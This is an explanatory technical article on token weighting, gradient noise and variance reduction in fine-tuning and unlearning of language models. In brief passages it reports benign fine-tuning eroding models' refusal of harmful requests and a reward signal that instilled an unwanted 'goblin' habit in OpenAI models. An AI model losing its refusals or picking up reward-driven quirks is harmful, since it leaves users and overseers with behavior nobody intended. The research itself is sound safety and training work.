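# Gradient noise and selective token weighting in targeted changes to language models

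## How a language model is trained and changed, token by token

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers often want to change one thing about a trained model, such as removing its knowledge of dangerous viruses or a verbal tic. They usually do this by training the model further, which tends to change more than they intended. Selective token weighting is meant to limit these side effects by giving each token in the training text a weight, so that the few tokens that carry the unwanted behavior count fully and the rest count little or not at all.

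One argument for the method, from optimization theory, is that tokens unrelated to the behavior only add noise, so training works better without them. Whether this is right depends on what a single token contributes to a training step.

### From text to training step

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the context "So long and thanks for" as an example. A model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next token, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The network first produces a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary (here 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5). The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

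To generate text, a program draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the context and repeats. In training the text already exists, so the program can compare the prediction with the token that actually follows. The loss on token t is

ℓₜ = −log pₜ(yₜ)

where yₜ is the token in the text and pₜ the predicted distribution. If "all" follows, the loss is 0.82; if "that" follows, it is 2.53. A certain and correct prediction costs nothing, and the loss grows without limit as the probability of the observed token goes to zero.

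The token losses in a sequence sum to the negative log probability of the whole text, and trainers usually divide this sum by the number of tokens. At every position, the model receives the true preceding text, regardless of its earlier predictions. This is called teacher forcing. A page of text therefore provides several hundred prediction problems, each with its own loss, and a trainer can weight some losses more heavily than others.

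The loss depends on the model's parameters θ, of which there may be billions. The per-token gradient gₜ is the direction in parameter space in which ℓₜ rises fastest. Training moves the parameters the other way:

θ ← θ − η · (average of gₜ over the mini-batch)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step, and the mini-batch is a small group of examples from the data. *Logistic Regression*, a chapter of the same textbook, presents the mini-batch as a compromise between single examples, which give choppy steps, and the entire data set, which gives a gradient that points the right way but takes a long time to compute. The gradient averaged over the mini-batch is an estimate of the full gradient, and gradient noise is the random, zero-mean error in that estimate.

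Pretraining repeats this step over an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues it on a smaller, chosen set, often with exactly the same loss.

### The gradient at the output scores

For the logits the gradient has a very simple form. Write zₖ for the logit of token k. Substituting the softmax into the loss gives

ℓ = −z_y + log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The derivative of the second term with respect to zₖ is exp(zₖ) divided by the total, which is just pₖ. The first term contributes −1 for the observed token and nothing for the others. Hence

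gradient at the logits = p − o

where o is a vector with 1 for the observed token and 0 everywhere else: predicted distribution minus observed token.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, the context is "She was born in", and the text continues with "Lagos". The last two rows of the table show the result of one step with learning rate 1, if the step could move the logits directly.

| | Paris | Lagos | Lima |
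|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Predicted probability | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Observed token | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient | 0.665 | −0.755 | 0.090 |
| Probability after a step toward "Lagos" | 0.362 | 0.551 | 0.087 |
| Probability after a step away from "Lagos" | 0.858 | 0.076 | 0.065 |

The step toward "Lagos" cuts the loss from 1.41 to 0.60. The push on the observed token has size 1 − p, so it is largest for the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability. In *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) attribute both the strength and the fragility of fine-tuning to this. A low probability can mean that the text contains something new, or that the text is wrong and the model had a good alternative, and the loss does not distinguish between the two cases.

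The step away from "Lagos" lowers its probability, as intended, but unintentionally lowers that of "Lima" too, and "Paris" gains everything the other two lose. The reversed step raises each competing logit in proportion to the probability the word already had, so the most likely competitor gains most. The push also grows as the suppression succeeds. With "Lagos" down to 0.076, the next push against it has size 0.924, which is larger than the first. Unlike ordinary training, this process does not slow down near its goal, which is one reason unlearning methods often need an extra mechanism to stop them.

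In a real network, a training step changes the logits only through the parameters that produce them. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to those parameters is gₜ = Jₜᵀ(pₜ − oₜ), where Jₜ holds the derivative of every logit with respect to every parameter. Because the same parameters produce the logits in every other context, a step on "Lagos" in one sentence also shifts predictions in sentences that were never in the batch. This systematic effect is called interference, and unlike gradient noise, it does not average out.

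### Weights on tokens

A trainer who wants some tokens to count more than others can minimize

L(θ) = Σₜ wₜ ℓₜ(θ)

whose gradient is Σₜ wₜ gₜ. Some methods compute the weight from the model's own current probabilities, in which case they typically hold it fixed while computing the gradient.

Setting every wₜ to 1 gives standard training. Restricting the weights to 0 and 1 gives a token mask, which removes some tokens from the loss but keeps them in the context. Masks are routine. For example, *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes models on questions and answers and computes the loss only on the answer tokens. The question tokens have weight zero but still affect every prediction in the answer.

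Token weights that look uniform can still differ because of how the loss is averaged. Maini and colleagues average the loss within each answer and then across answers, so a token in a ten-token answer counts twice as much as one in a twenty-token answer.

A negative weight turns gradient descent into ascent and lowers the observed token's probability. Li, He and colleagues show that a nonnegative weight can strengthen, weaken or cancel the push toward the observed token at that token's own logits, but cannot reverse it. They limit the claim to this direct effect. Tokens share parameters, so raising one token's probability may well lower another's elsewhere.

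### What a targeted change is

A targeted change is a training run meant to alter one behavior or one body of knowledge and leave everything else unchanged. Any unwanted change outside that target is called collateral damage.

Unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a model, has the largest literature of any targeted change. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to remove knowledge useful for biological and cyber attacks from the chat model Zephyr-7B. With CUT, the method in their preprint, accuracy on four-choice biosecurity questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. The average score on MMLU, a broad exam in 57 subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But accuracy dropped steeply in virology and computer security, the exam subjects closest to the target, and the model lost introductory material that nobody considers dangerous. CUT works on the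 network's internal activations and does not weight token losses, so unintended damage is not limited to any one technique.

One example of removing a habit comes from OpenAI, whose models began to put goblins and gremlins into their answers from GPT-5.1 on. Mentions of "goblin" rose by 175%, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The source was a reward signal used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but two thirds of the mentions of "goblin". OpenAI retired the personality, dropped the reward and filtered out training data containing creature words, as Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* recounts. Filtering out an example amounts to giving every token in it zero weight, including the harmless ones. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt of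 its coding tool as a stopgap, according to its post *Where the goblins came from*.

Teaching a model something new can easily damage its habit of declining harmful requests, even when the trainer wants to preserve it. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports 21 fine-tunes of seven chat models on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and responses. These runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and freezes the rest. Refusal weakened in all 21, and compliance with harmful requests rose by a median of 22 percentage points. Training on data for narrow tasks mostly changed compliance by only a few points, although grade-school mathematics problems weakened refusal in one model by 23 to 35 points. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) proposes a method called PACT to preserve refusals. It holds the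 model to a safe reference model's confidence on a small set of safety-related tokens and leaves the others largely free.

### Forget sets, retain sets and the KL penalty

Unlearning experiments use a forget set, which is text whose influence the trainer wants to remove, and a retain set, which is text on which performance should not change. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, write the common objective as a retain loss summed over the retain set plus a forget loss summed over the forget set, with a weight between 0 and 1 on each forget token. If the retain loss is the ordinary loss and the forget loss is the ordinary loss with its sign reversed, this is the weighted objective again, with wₜ = 1 on retain tokens and wₜ between −1 and 0 on forget tokens.

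Ordinary training on the retain set has a drawback. It keeps teaching the retain text, and so it moves the model even where nothing has gone wrong. The alternative is a KL penalty, which punishes departure from the original model's output probabilities. With qₜ for the original model's distribution and pₜ for the current one, the penalty at one position is

KL(qₜ ‖ pₜ) = Σₖ qₜ(k) log [qₜ(k) / pₜ(k)]

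and the trainer averages it over the retain set. It is zero when the two distributions agree. Its gradient at the logits is pₜ − qₜ, the same expression as before with the original prediction in place of the observed token. At the start of training p equals q, so the penalty contributes nothing to the first step. It begins to pull only once the model has drifted.

Both kinds of retain term protect what their text covers. Li, Pan and colleagues used general encyclopedia text as their retain set. They attribute their model's loss of virology knowledge partly to that choice, because such text gives the method little guidance on how to separate dangerous biology from ordinary biology.

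### Three test sets

TOFU consists of 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. Researchers first train a model on all the pairs, then try to remove what it learned about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. They compare the edited model with one that was never trained on those authors, and check what the edited model can still answer about the remaining authors, real authors and the world in general.

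*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses 200 famous real people as targets and supplies only the target and the original model, with no forget or retain text. Its 13,131 probes about the targets, more than half of them adversarial, test whether the knowledge was removed, and 11,379 probes about closely related facts test whether other knowledge was lost too.

The version of WMDP that Li, Pan and colleagues published at a 2024 conference has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. A method should lower accuracy on these questions toward that of random guessing without lowering scores on general tests such as MMLU.

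All three benchmarks remain in use. Yüce and colleagues test on TOFU and RWKU, and in November 2026 *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) used TOFU and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) used WMDP. The benchmarks pose different problems. In TOFU, the experimenters train the knowledge into the model themselves and can list every sentence that taught it. Knowledge of a famous person, as in RWKU, or of virology, as in WMDP, comes from pretraining and is scattered over more documents than anyone can find, so any forget set is a stand-in for those documents. For RWKU, Jin and colleagues suggest letting the original model write the forget set.

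### The question

Maini and colleagues tried four simple unlearning methods on TOFU, all of which weighted every answer token equally. Knowledge closer to the forgotten material suffered more damage. In one run that combined gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, scores fell sharply on the retained invented authors, fell less on real authors, and hardly changed on general facts. Adding a KL penalty did not prevent breakdown. After two passes over the forget set, one model trained with the penalty answered a question about an author's plans with a phrase that ended in "running running running". Even when there were only two authors to forget, a statistical test could distinguish every unlearned model from one that had never seen those authors.

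Equal weights might be a poor choice. For example, one answer in the data is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." Only the last two words contain the fact to be forgotten, but gradient ascent on the whole sentence also lowers the probability of "writes", "in" and "genre", which the model needs for every other author. Yüce and colleagues separate forget-specific tokens, such as names, dates and attributes, from structural tokens that a model would produce without having seen the forget set. More generally, target tokens are the tokens in the training text that carry the behavior or knowledge to be changed, and off-target tokens are all the others.

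So a trainer could put a weight of −1 on "Historical Fiction" and 0 on the rest, so that training no longer directly lowers the probability of "writes in the genre of". But the gradient for "Historical Fiction" still affects parameters the model uses for other authors, including those who do write historical fiction, and changing the weights on the other tokens in that sentence doesn't change the direction of this gradient. This leaves open whether the choice of wₜ can remove one behavior without affecting others.

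## Gradient noise and systematic interference

Masking "writes in the genre of" could help for two reasons. The gradients from those words push the model toward changes unrelated to Carmen Montenegro, and they add random error to the gradient estimate. More data removes the random error but not the push toward unrelated changes. If random error were the main problem, a larger batch would work as well as masking.

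### How noise falls with batch size

Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on training example i, and G the mean of these gradients over all the data. The covariance matrix Σ (here a matrix, not a sum) describes how the individual gradients scatter around the mean:

Σ = E[(gᵢ − G)(gᵢ − G)ᵀ]

The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each component of the gradient. The sum of the diagonal is the trace, tr(Σ), which is the average squared distance between one example's gradient and G.

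A mini-batch of B independent examples gives the estimate G_est = (g₁ + … + g_B)/B, whose expected value is G. Variances of independent quantities add, so the sum in brackets has covariance BΣ. Dividing the sum by B divides its covariance by B², which leaves

cov(G_est) = Σ/B

The standard deviation therefore falls as 1/√B, so halving it takes four times as many examples. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) adds a correction for small data sets. If the trainer draws the batch without replacement from D examples, the covariance scales with 1/B − 1/D, which is zero when the batch contains all D examples.

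Noise has a cost even though its mean is zero. For a step of size η, the expected loss afterwards is approximately

L − η|G|² + ½η²(GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. The noise is absent from the term in η, because errors in opposite directions cancel there. It remains in the curvature term, so a trainer with noisy gradients has to take smaller steps.

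### The simple noise scale

Whether a given amount of noise matters depends on the size of the gradient it obscures. McCandlish and colleagues introduced a ratio for this, the simple noise scale:

B_simple = tr(Σ) / |G|²

The expected squared error of a mini-batch gradient, relative to |G|², is B_simple/B. The error is typically as large as the gradient when the batch size equals the noise scale, and a tenth as large as the gradient when the batch size is a hundred times the noise scale.

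The noise scale was originally meant to predict the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches speed up training very little. Choosing η to minimize the expected loss above gives a noise scale that includes the curvature, tr(HΣ)/(GᵀHG). A step with a batch of that size makes half the progress of a noise-free step. If the loss curves equally in every direction, H cancels, leaving the simple noise scale. McCandlish and colleagues call that assumption unrealistic, but the simple version predicted the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten across their tasks.

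Computing Σ directly is out of the question for a model with billions of parameters, since the matrix has a row and a column for each. Two batch sizes are enough to estimate its trace, because the expected squared length of a mini-batch gradient is |G|² + tr(Σ)/B. Measuring this length at a small and a large batch size gives two equations in two unknowns:

tr(Σ) ≈ (|G_small|² − |G_big|²) / (1/B_small − 1/B_big)

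|G|² ≈ (B_big|G_big|² − B_small|G_small|²) / (B_big − B_small)

Suppose the squared length of the gradient averages 101 for single examples and 2 for batches of 100. Then tr(Σ) = 99/0.99 = 100 and |G|² = (200 − 101)/99 = 1, so their ratio, the noise scale, is 100 examples. Both estimates fluctuate widely, so practitioners average each over many steps before taking the ratio. In simulations reported in *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (Gray, Tiwari and colleagues, 2024), the estimated noise scale was most precise when the small batch was a single example, and the size of the large batch made no difference.

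### Measured values

McCandlish and colleagues measured a noise scale of about 1,000 tokens early in the training of a small recurrent language model, and 150,000 on average over the run. The noise scale grows because the mean gradient shrinks as the model improves, while the scatter between examples stays roughly the same. They counted in tokens because the noise scale depended mainly on the total number of tokens, regardless of how these were divided into sequences.

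*OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) is the largest open collection of noise scale measurements. It covers the full course of 433 training runs, 178 of them on language models with 22 million to 1 billion parameters. In well-tuned language runs, the noise scale ended at about 0.5 to 1 million tokens. Models of different sizes had similar noise scales at the same loss. The learning rate mattered much more than model size. Raising it by factors of 8 and 16 changed the measured noise scale by nearly a factor of ten. The noise scale therefore depends on the training run and when it is measured, not only on the data.

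The noise scale has predicted the critical batch size less well for language models. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested it on OLMo, an open model family, at 1 and 7 billion parameters. They restarted training from saved checkpoints with different batch sizes and looked for the largest batch that still matched the loss of the smaller ones after 2 billion tokens. This critical size rose quickly from near zero and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or about 17 million tokens. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude lower. Aach and colleagues also found that it underestimates the critical size for language models, but by much less, and they point out that Merrill and colleagues used a more permissive definition of that size. *Supercharging Olmo-core*, a 2026 report on training OLMo-type models, treats the simple noise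 scale as a useful intuition and not an exact estimator.

This dispute is about how fast training goes at a given batch size. It does not affect the formula for the squared relative error, B_simple/B, which does not depend on curvature. The formula suggests that large pretraining runs already average away most of their noise. *LIBRA* (2026) reports that Llama 3's batch size grew from 4 million to 16 million tokens during training. If the noise scale had been 1 million tokens, the error at the final batch size would have been a quarter of the gradient's length.

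Fine-tuning uses much smaller batches, and noise can be a problem there. In *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* (2026), experimenters trained Qwen3-8B to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They estimated the slope of the loss along one random direction, using 200 different batches at each size. The noise was as large as the median slope at a batch size of about 128 to 256 reviews, and training with smaller batches was unstable.

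### Three things called noise

Sampling noise is the random error from the choice of batch, which cancels over many batches.

Off-target pull is the mean gradient of the off-target tokens. If every answer about an author contains "writes in the genre of", gradient ascent lowers the probability of that phrase in every batch, so the effect is systematic rather than random. With uniform weights, this pull is part of the exact gradient of the trainer's chosen loss, and it is an error only relative to the change the trainer wanted.

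Wrong labels are errors in the training text. Suppose 100 training sentences begin "She was born in", and 80 continue correctly with "Lagos" while 20 continue incorrectly with "Lima". The average gradient at the logits is the predicted distribution minus the average observed one, so training converges to a probability of 0.8 for "Lagos" and 0.2 for "Lima". A larger batch only makes the model learn the 20% error rate more accurately. A token mask doesn't help either if "Lima" is in a target position.

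Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, make the distinction precise by writing each gradient estimate as the true gradient plus a bias b plus zero-mean noise n. In a simple version of their result, the noise has variance at most σ² and the bias has squared length at most ζ². After T steps of size η, the average squared length of the true gradient, which would be zero at a minimum, is at most

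2F/(ηT) + ηKσ² + ζ²

where F is how far the loss started above its minimum, and K limits how quickly the gradient can change. More steps shrink the first term and smaller steps shrink the second, but ζ² stays. A bias that fades along with the true gradient does no lasting harm in their analysis. Off-target pull has no reason to fade in that way, because the words in "writes in the genre of" can go on producing gradients after the model has lost the fact. The bound applies to minimizing a loss, so it does not carry over directly to gradient ascent, but the same three-part split does.

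### A worked example

Suppose a training sequence has 100 tokens, 5 of which are target tokens. Each target token's gradient has mean 1 along a direction u, which removes the unwanted behavior. Each other token's gradient has mean m along a direction v, which is perpendicular to u and changes something the trainer wants to keep. Every token's gradient also has independent noise with variance 1 in each direction. All token weights are 1.

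Summed over the sequence, the signal along u is 5. The noise variances add to 100, so the noise has a standard deviation of 10 in each direction, twice the signal. The off-target pull along v is 95m. Averaging the summed gradients of B sequences reduces the noise to 10/√B and does nothing to the other two quantities. With m = 0.1:

| Sequences averaged | Signal along u | Noise, standard deviation | Off-target pull along v |
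|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 9.5 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.1 | 9.5 |

When 5% of tokens are targets and each off-target token contributes a tenth as much to the gradient as a target token, the off-target tokens together contribute nearly twice as much as the target tokens. The two totals are equal when m, the ratio of an off-target token's contribution to a target token's, is 5/95, or about 0.053.

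Using small batches changes little, because noise also averages out over successive steps. If the gradients stay roughly constant, 100 steps with 4 sequences per step add up to a signal of 500, noise of 50 and a pull of 950, all multiplied by the learning rate. Methods that lower variance, including importance sampling, reduce the noise, which is the smallest of the three terms.

The noise scale cannot detect the pull, and it falls when it should rise. If we count only the directions u and v, tr(Σ) is 200 per sequence. Without any pull, |G|² is 25 and the noise scale is 8 sequences. With m = 0.1, |G|² rises to about 115 and the noise scale falls to 1.7. The gradient is cleaner by this measure, but most of it now points along v.

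The example understates the harm noise can do. Suppose the model is at a minimum of its loss on some text where the trainer wants to preserve performance. Any movement away from that minimum raises the loss, whether the movement is random or systematic. But the expected damage from noise grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the damage from a steady pull grows with the square of the number of steps. A larger batch reduces the damage from noise but not the damage from a steady pull.

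Work on selective unlearning often uses "noise" for both sampling noise and systematic interference. Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, argue that training on all tokens "introduces gradient noise". They assume a set of directions that remove the targeted knowledge, and define noise as the squared length of everything in the gradient outside that set. In the worked example, this is the squared component along v, with an expected value of 90.25 + 100/B. Increasing the batch from 1 sequence to 100 cuts it from about 190 to 91, but no batch size takes it below 90.25. They define signal as the squared component along u, which includes the sampling noise in that direction, so its expected value for a single sequence is 125 instead of 25. A mask may well reduce both kinds of error, but a trainer who mistakes systematic interference for sampling noise could expect a larger batch to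 remove it.

### Training without sampling noise

Full-batch training separates the two effects. It computes the gradient on all the data at every step, so it has no sampling noise, and any damage that remains must have another cause.

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, studied a case that also rules out wrong labels as the cause of forgetting. A linear model learns several tasks in turn, training on each until it fits perfectly. The model can forget earlier tasks even though a single setting of the weights would fit all of them. For example, suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and both weights start at zero. The first task is one example, x = (1, 0) with label 1, and training ends at w = (1, 0). The second is x = (0.6, 0.8) with label 1.4. Gradient descent moves the weights along (0.6, 0.8) until the new example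 fits, at w = (1.48, 0.64). The prediction for the first example is now 1.48 instead of 1, although w = (1, 1) would fit both.

If the second input had been (0, 1), there would have been no damage. Evron and colleagues found that two tasks, each seen once, interfere most when the angle between them is intermediate. In their setting, full-batch and mini-batch training converge to the same weights, so sampling noise does not change the damage. A linear model is far simpler than a language model, but it shows that collateral damage can occur without noise or errors in the data.

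The evidence from neural networks is less direct. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, found forgetting in every kind of network training they tried, even when the data distribution never changed. However, they use an unusual definition of forgetting, the change in a model's average predictions after it trains on targets drawn from its own predictions. Their result therefore does not show how much of the forgetting comes from sampling noise and how much from interference between examples.

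*Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022) finds that deterministic training does not cause forgetting, where forgetting means that an attacker can no longer tell whether a particular example was in the training data. An attacker who knew the full training set and the order of the batches could still tell perfectly after 45 further passes over the data. This is compatible with the finding that deterministic training can make a model worse at a task it had learned, because a model can keep a detectable trace of an example and still get worse at the task.

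The full-batch test would take little compute for unlearning. Forgetting 20 authors in TOFU involves only 400 question-answer pairs, few enough to compute the gradient on all of them at every step, once with uniform weights and once with a mask.

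## Importance sampling and variance reduction

Full-batch training is practical only for small data sets. Importance sampling and control variates reduce sampling noise with less computation. Both leave the expected gradient unchanged, so they can speed up training but cannot by themselves preserve one behavior while changing another.

### Drawing some examples more often

Suppose there are N training examples with gradients g₁, …, g_N and mean G. Uniform sampling draws each example with probability 1/N. In importance sampling, the trainer draws example i with a different probability pᵢ and uses the estimate

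gᵢ / (N pᵢ)

An example that comes up twice as often as under uniform sampling counts half as much each time. To find the expected value, multiply each possible estimate by its probability and add:

Σᵢ pᵢ · gᵢ/(N pᵢ) = (1/N) Σᵢ gᵢ = G

The probabilities cancel in the expectation, so the estimate is unbiased for any pᵢ, as long as every example with a nonzero gradient has some chance of being sampled.

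The variance does depend on the probabilities. Summed over all components of the gradient, it is the expected squared length of the estimate minus the squared length of its mean:

V = (1/N²) Σᵢ |gᵢ|²/pᵢ − |G|²

The first term is the mean square of the estimate's length, |gᵢ|/(N pᵢ). The mean of that length is (1/N) Σᵢ |gᵢ| for every choice of pᵢ, because the probabilities cancel again. A mean square is never smaller than the square of the mean, and the two are equal only if the quantity is constant. The variance is therefore lowest when every draw gives an estimate of the same length, which requires

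pᵢ = |gᵢ| / Σⱼ |gⱼ|

The minimum variance is the square of the average gradient length, minus |G|². Alain, Lamb and colleagues (2015), in *Variance Reduction in SGD by Distributed Importance Sampling*, proved this for gradients with any number of components.

Suppose a model has one parameter and four training examples, whose gradients are 9, 1, 1 and 1. Their mean is 3.

| Sampling | Chance of drawing the 9 | Estimate from the 9 | Estimate from a 1 | Expected estimate | Variance |
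|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.25 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| Proportional to gradient length | 0.75 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Large gradient drawn too rarely | 0.01 | 225 | 0.76 | 3 | 498 |
| Proportional, without dividing by N pᵢ | 0.75 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 12 |

Optimal sampling reaches zero variance here because all four gradients have the same sign. If they were 9, −1, −1 and −1, the best probabilities would only reduce the variance from 18.75 to 6.75. Some variance also remains in a large network, because importance sampling can make the estimates equally long but can't align gradients that point in many directions.

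Without the correction, the expected gradient is 7, which is the gradient of an objective that gives the first example three quarters of the total weight. Weakening the correction also changes the objective. In *Biased Importance Sampling for Deep Neural Network Training*, Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2017) sampled examples in proportion to their loss and divided by the sampling probability raised to a power below 1. They showed that this minimizes the loss raised to a power above 1, which puts more emphasis on the worst-predicted examples.

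### Importance sampling in neural networks

Computing the optimal probabilities requires the gradient length of every example, and these lengths change whenever the model does. Alain and colleagues used one machine to train the model while three others kept recomputing gradient lengths and storing them in a database. The stored lengths were always somewhat out of date, which raises the variance but leaves the estimate unbiased, because the trainer divides by the probabilities it actually used.

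The experiment compared importance sampling with uniform sampling on about 600,000 images of house numbers, with 50 runs per setting. Importance sampling lowered the training loss faster. With the lower of two learning rates, it reached zero loss in about an hour, while ordinary training kept improving for six hours. This did not improve accuracy on new images. The final test error was 7.56% with importance sampling and 7.54% without.

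Alain and colleagues used a shortcut to compute the length of each example's gradient. In a fully connected layer, this is the length of the layer's input times the length of the gradient at the layer's output. The shortcut fails for layers that reuse their parameters, such as convolutional and recurrent layers. Computing the lengths directly is slow. In their 2017 experiments on handwritten digits, Katharopoulos and Fleuret found that sampling by gradient length was more than 100 times slower than sampling by loss.

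*Not All Samples Are Created Equal* (Katharopoulos and Fleuret, 2018) replaced the full gradient with the gradient at the output scores. For a softmax classifier this is p − o, which is available as soon as the network has made its prediction. On image data, its length correlated almost perfectly with that of the full gradient, whereas the loss predicted the full gradient's length well only for examples with very small gradients.

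Their method scores a large random batch, for instance 640 images, and draws 128 of them for the training step. Early in training all gradients have about the same length, so scoring them would waste time. The method therefore estimates how much larger a uniformly sampled batch would have to be to reduce noise by the same amount, and uses importance sampling only when this factor passes a threshold.

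Each method ran for the same amount of time, including the time for scoring. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the test error fell from 8.7% to 7.9%. The largest gain came from fine-tuning a network pretrained on general photographs to recognize indoor scenes. After half an hour, its error was 28.06%, compared with 33.74% under uniform sampling. Katharopoulos and Fleuret attribute this gain to the pretrained network soon handling many examples correctly. Fine-tuning a language model could benefit for the same reason, but they did not test that.

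### Effective sample size and large weights

In the table, drawing the large gradient only 1% of the time raised the variance to 498. The estimate is still right on average, but it is usually 0.76 and occasionally 225. This can happen in practice when a stored gradient length is out of date, so that an example with a large gradient has a low probability of being drawn. Alain and colleagues guarded against this by adding a constant to every stored length, which moves the probabilities toward uniform and gives up some of the variance reduction.

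The usual measure of how much a few large weights hurt is the effective sample size. Take a weighted average of n independent quantities, each with variance σ². Its variance is σ² Σₖwₖ² / (Σₖwₖ)². An unweighted average of m such quantities has variance σ²/m, so the two are equally noisy when m is

n_eff = (Σₖ wₖ)² / Σₖ wₖ²

With equal weights, the effective sample size is n. If one of 100 quantities has weight 99 and the rest have weight 1, it is 198²/9,900, or about 4. Half of the total weight is on a single quantity, and the other 99 can do little to offset its error. Similarly, if the tokens in a long text are equally noisy but a few of them carry most of the loss weight, the gradient is as noisy as one from a very short text.

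Effective sample size is a poor guide to importance sampling in training, however, because it ignores the gradients that the weights multiply. Under optimal sampling in the four-gradient example, the weights are 1/3 for the large gradient and 3 for the small ones. The effective sample size is then 43% of the number of draws, even though the variance is zero. Kutsuna (2025) points out in *Exploring Variance Reduction in Importance Sampling for Efficient DNN Training* that effective sample size can never exceed the batch size, so it cannot show an improvement over uniform sampling.

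Kutsuna proposed an effective minibatch size instead:

B_eff = B × (variance under uniform sampling) / (variance under importance sampling)

The trainer can estimate both variances from the examples already drawn. With rᵢ = 1/(N pᵢ), the average of rᵢ|gᵢ|² over those draws estimates the mean squared gradient length under uniform sampling, so no uniform draws are needed. In the example, this average is 0.75 × 27 + 0.25 × 3 = 21, and subtracting the squared mean, 9, gives the uniform variance of 12.

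To check the measure, Kutsuna trained a small network on images of clothing, using importance sampling with batches of 128, and recorded B_eff at every step. Kutsuna then trained a second network with uniform sampling, setting the batch size at each step to the recorded B_eff and adjusting the learning rate to match. The two networks had nearly the same training loss and test error throughout, so in this experiment importance sampling had nearly the same effect as a larger batch.

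Kutsuna's method added almost no time per step because it estimated each example's gradient length from earlier visits to that example. The method of Katharopoulos and Fleuret took about three times as long in the same tests. After 12,500 steps, Kutsuna's method had an error of 9.05% on clothing images, compared with 10.32% for ordinary training. After 25,000 steps, the errors were 8.83% and 9.21%, and in one of the longest runs on another image set there was no gain.

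### Control variates and SVRG

A control variate reduces noise by subtracting a related quantity whose mean is known. To estimate the mean of X with the help of a correlated quantity Y, use

Z = X − Y + E[Y]

The terms in Y cancel on average, so Z has the same mean as X. Its variance is Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(X, Y), which is lower than Var(X) if the covariance exceeds half of Var(Y).

Stochastic variance reduced gradient (SVRG), which Johnson and Zhang introduced in 2013, applies this to training. From time to time the trainer saves a snapshot of the parameters, θ_s, and computes its gradient over all the data, G(θ_s). Each following step uses

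gᵢ(θ) − gᵢ(θ_s) + G(θ_s)

Suppose the four gradients were 8, 1, 1 and 2 at the snapshot and are now 9, 1, 1 and 1. Both sets have mean 3. Subtracting each example's snapshot gradient from its current one and adding the snapshot mean gives corrected estimates of 4, 3, 3 and 2, which have a variance of 0.5 instead of 12. The correction works because an example that had a large gradient at the snapshot still has one. Once the old and new gradients are unrelated, subtracting the old one adds its noise and roughly doubles the variance.

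*On the Ineffectiveness of Variance Reduced Optimization for Deep Learning* (Defazio and Bottou, 2018) measured how long the correction stays useful. By its estimate, SVRG has to cut the variance to less than a third to make up for its extra gradient computations. In LeNet, an old image classifier with 62,000 parameters, SVRG cut the variance by a factor of two to four early in training. In two modern networks with about 1.5 million parameters or more, before the first reduction in the learning rate, it increased the variance for most of each pass through the data. Even 2% of the way through a pass, it had only halved the variance.

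The larger networks moved away from the snapshot too fast. Defazio and Bottou compared LeNet with one of the modern networks and found that the gradient changed at a similar rate per unit of distance, but the modern network moved much farther. Taking snapshots more often would have taken too much computation. SVRG did not improve test error on the larger problems, and switching it on late in training did not help either. Katharopoulos and Fleuret also found that ordinary training with momentum, which averages recent gradients, did much better than SVRG and two of its variants.

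Yin, Xu and colleagues (2023) later had some success with a weaker correction. In *A Coefficient Makes SVRG Effective*, they multiplied the correction by a coefficient α. Minimizing Var(X − αY) gives α = Cov(X, Y)/Var(Y), so the coefficient should shrink as the snapshot goes out of date. The best average value was close to 1 for a model with one layer, about 0.6 with two layers and about 0.4 with four. A coefficient that declined during training lowered the training loss of all six image models they tested on ImageNet, a large photo collection. Accuracy on new images rose for three models, stayed the same for one and fell for two.

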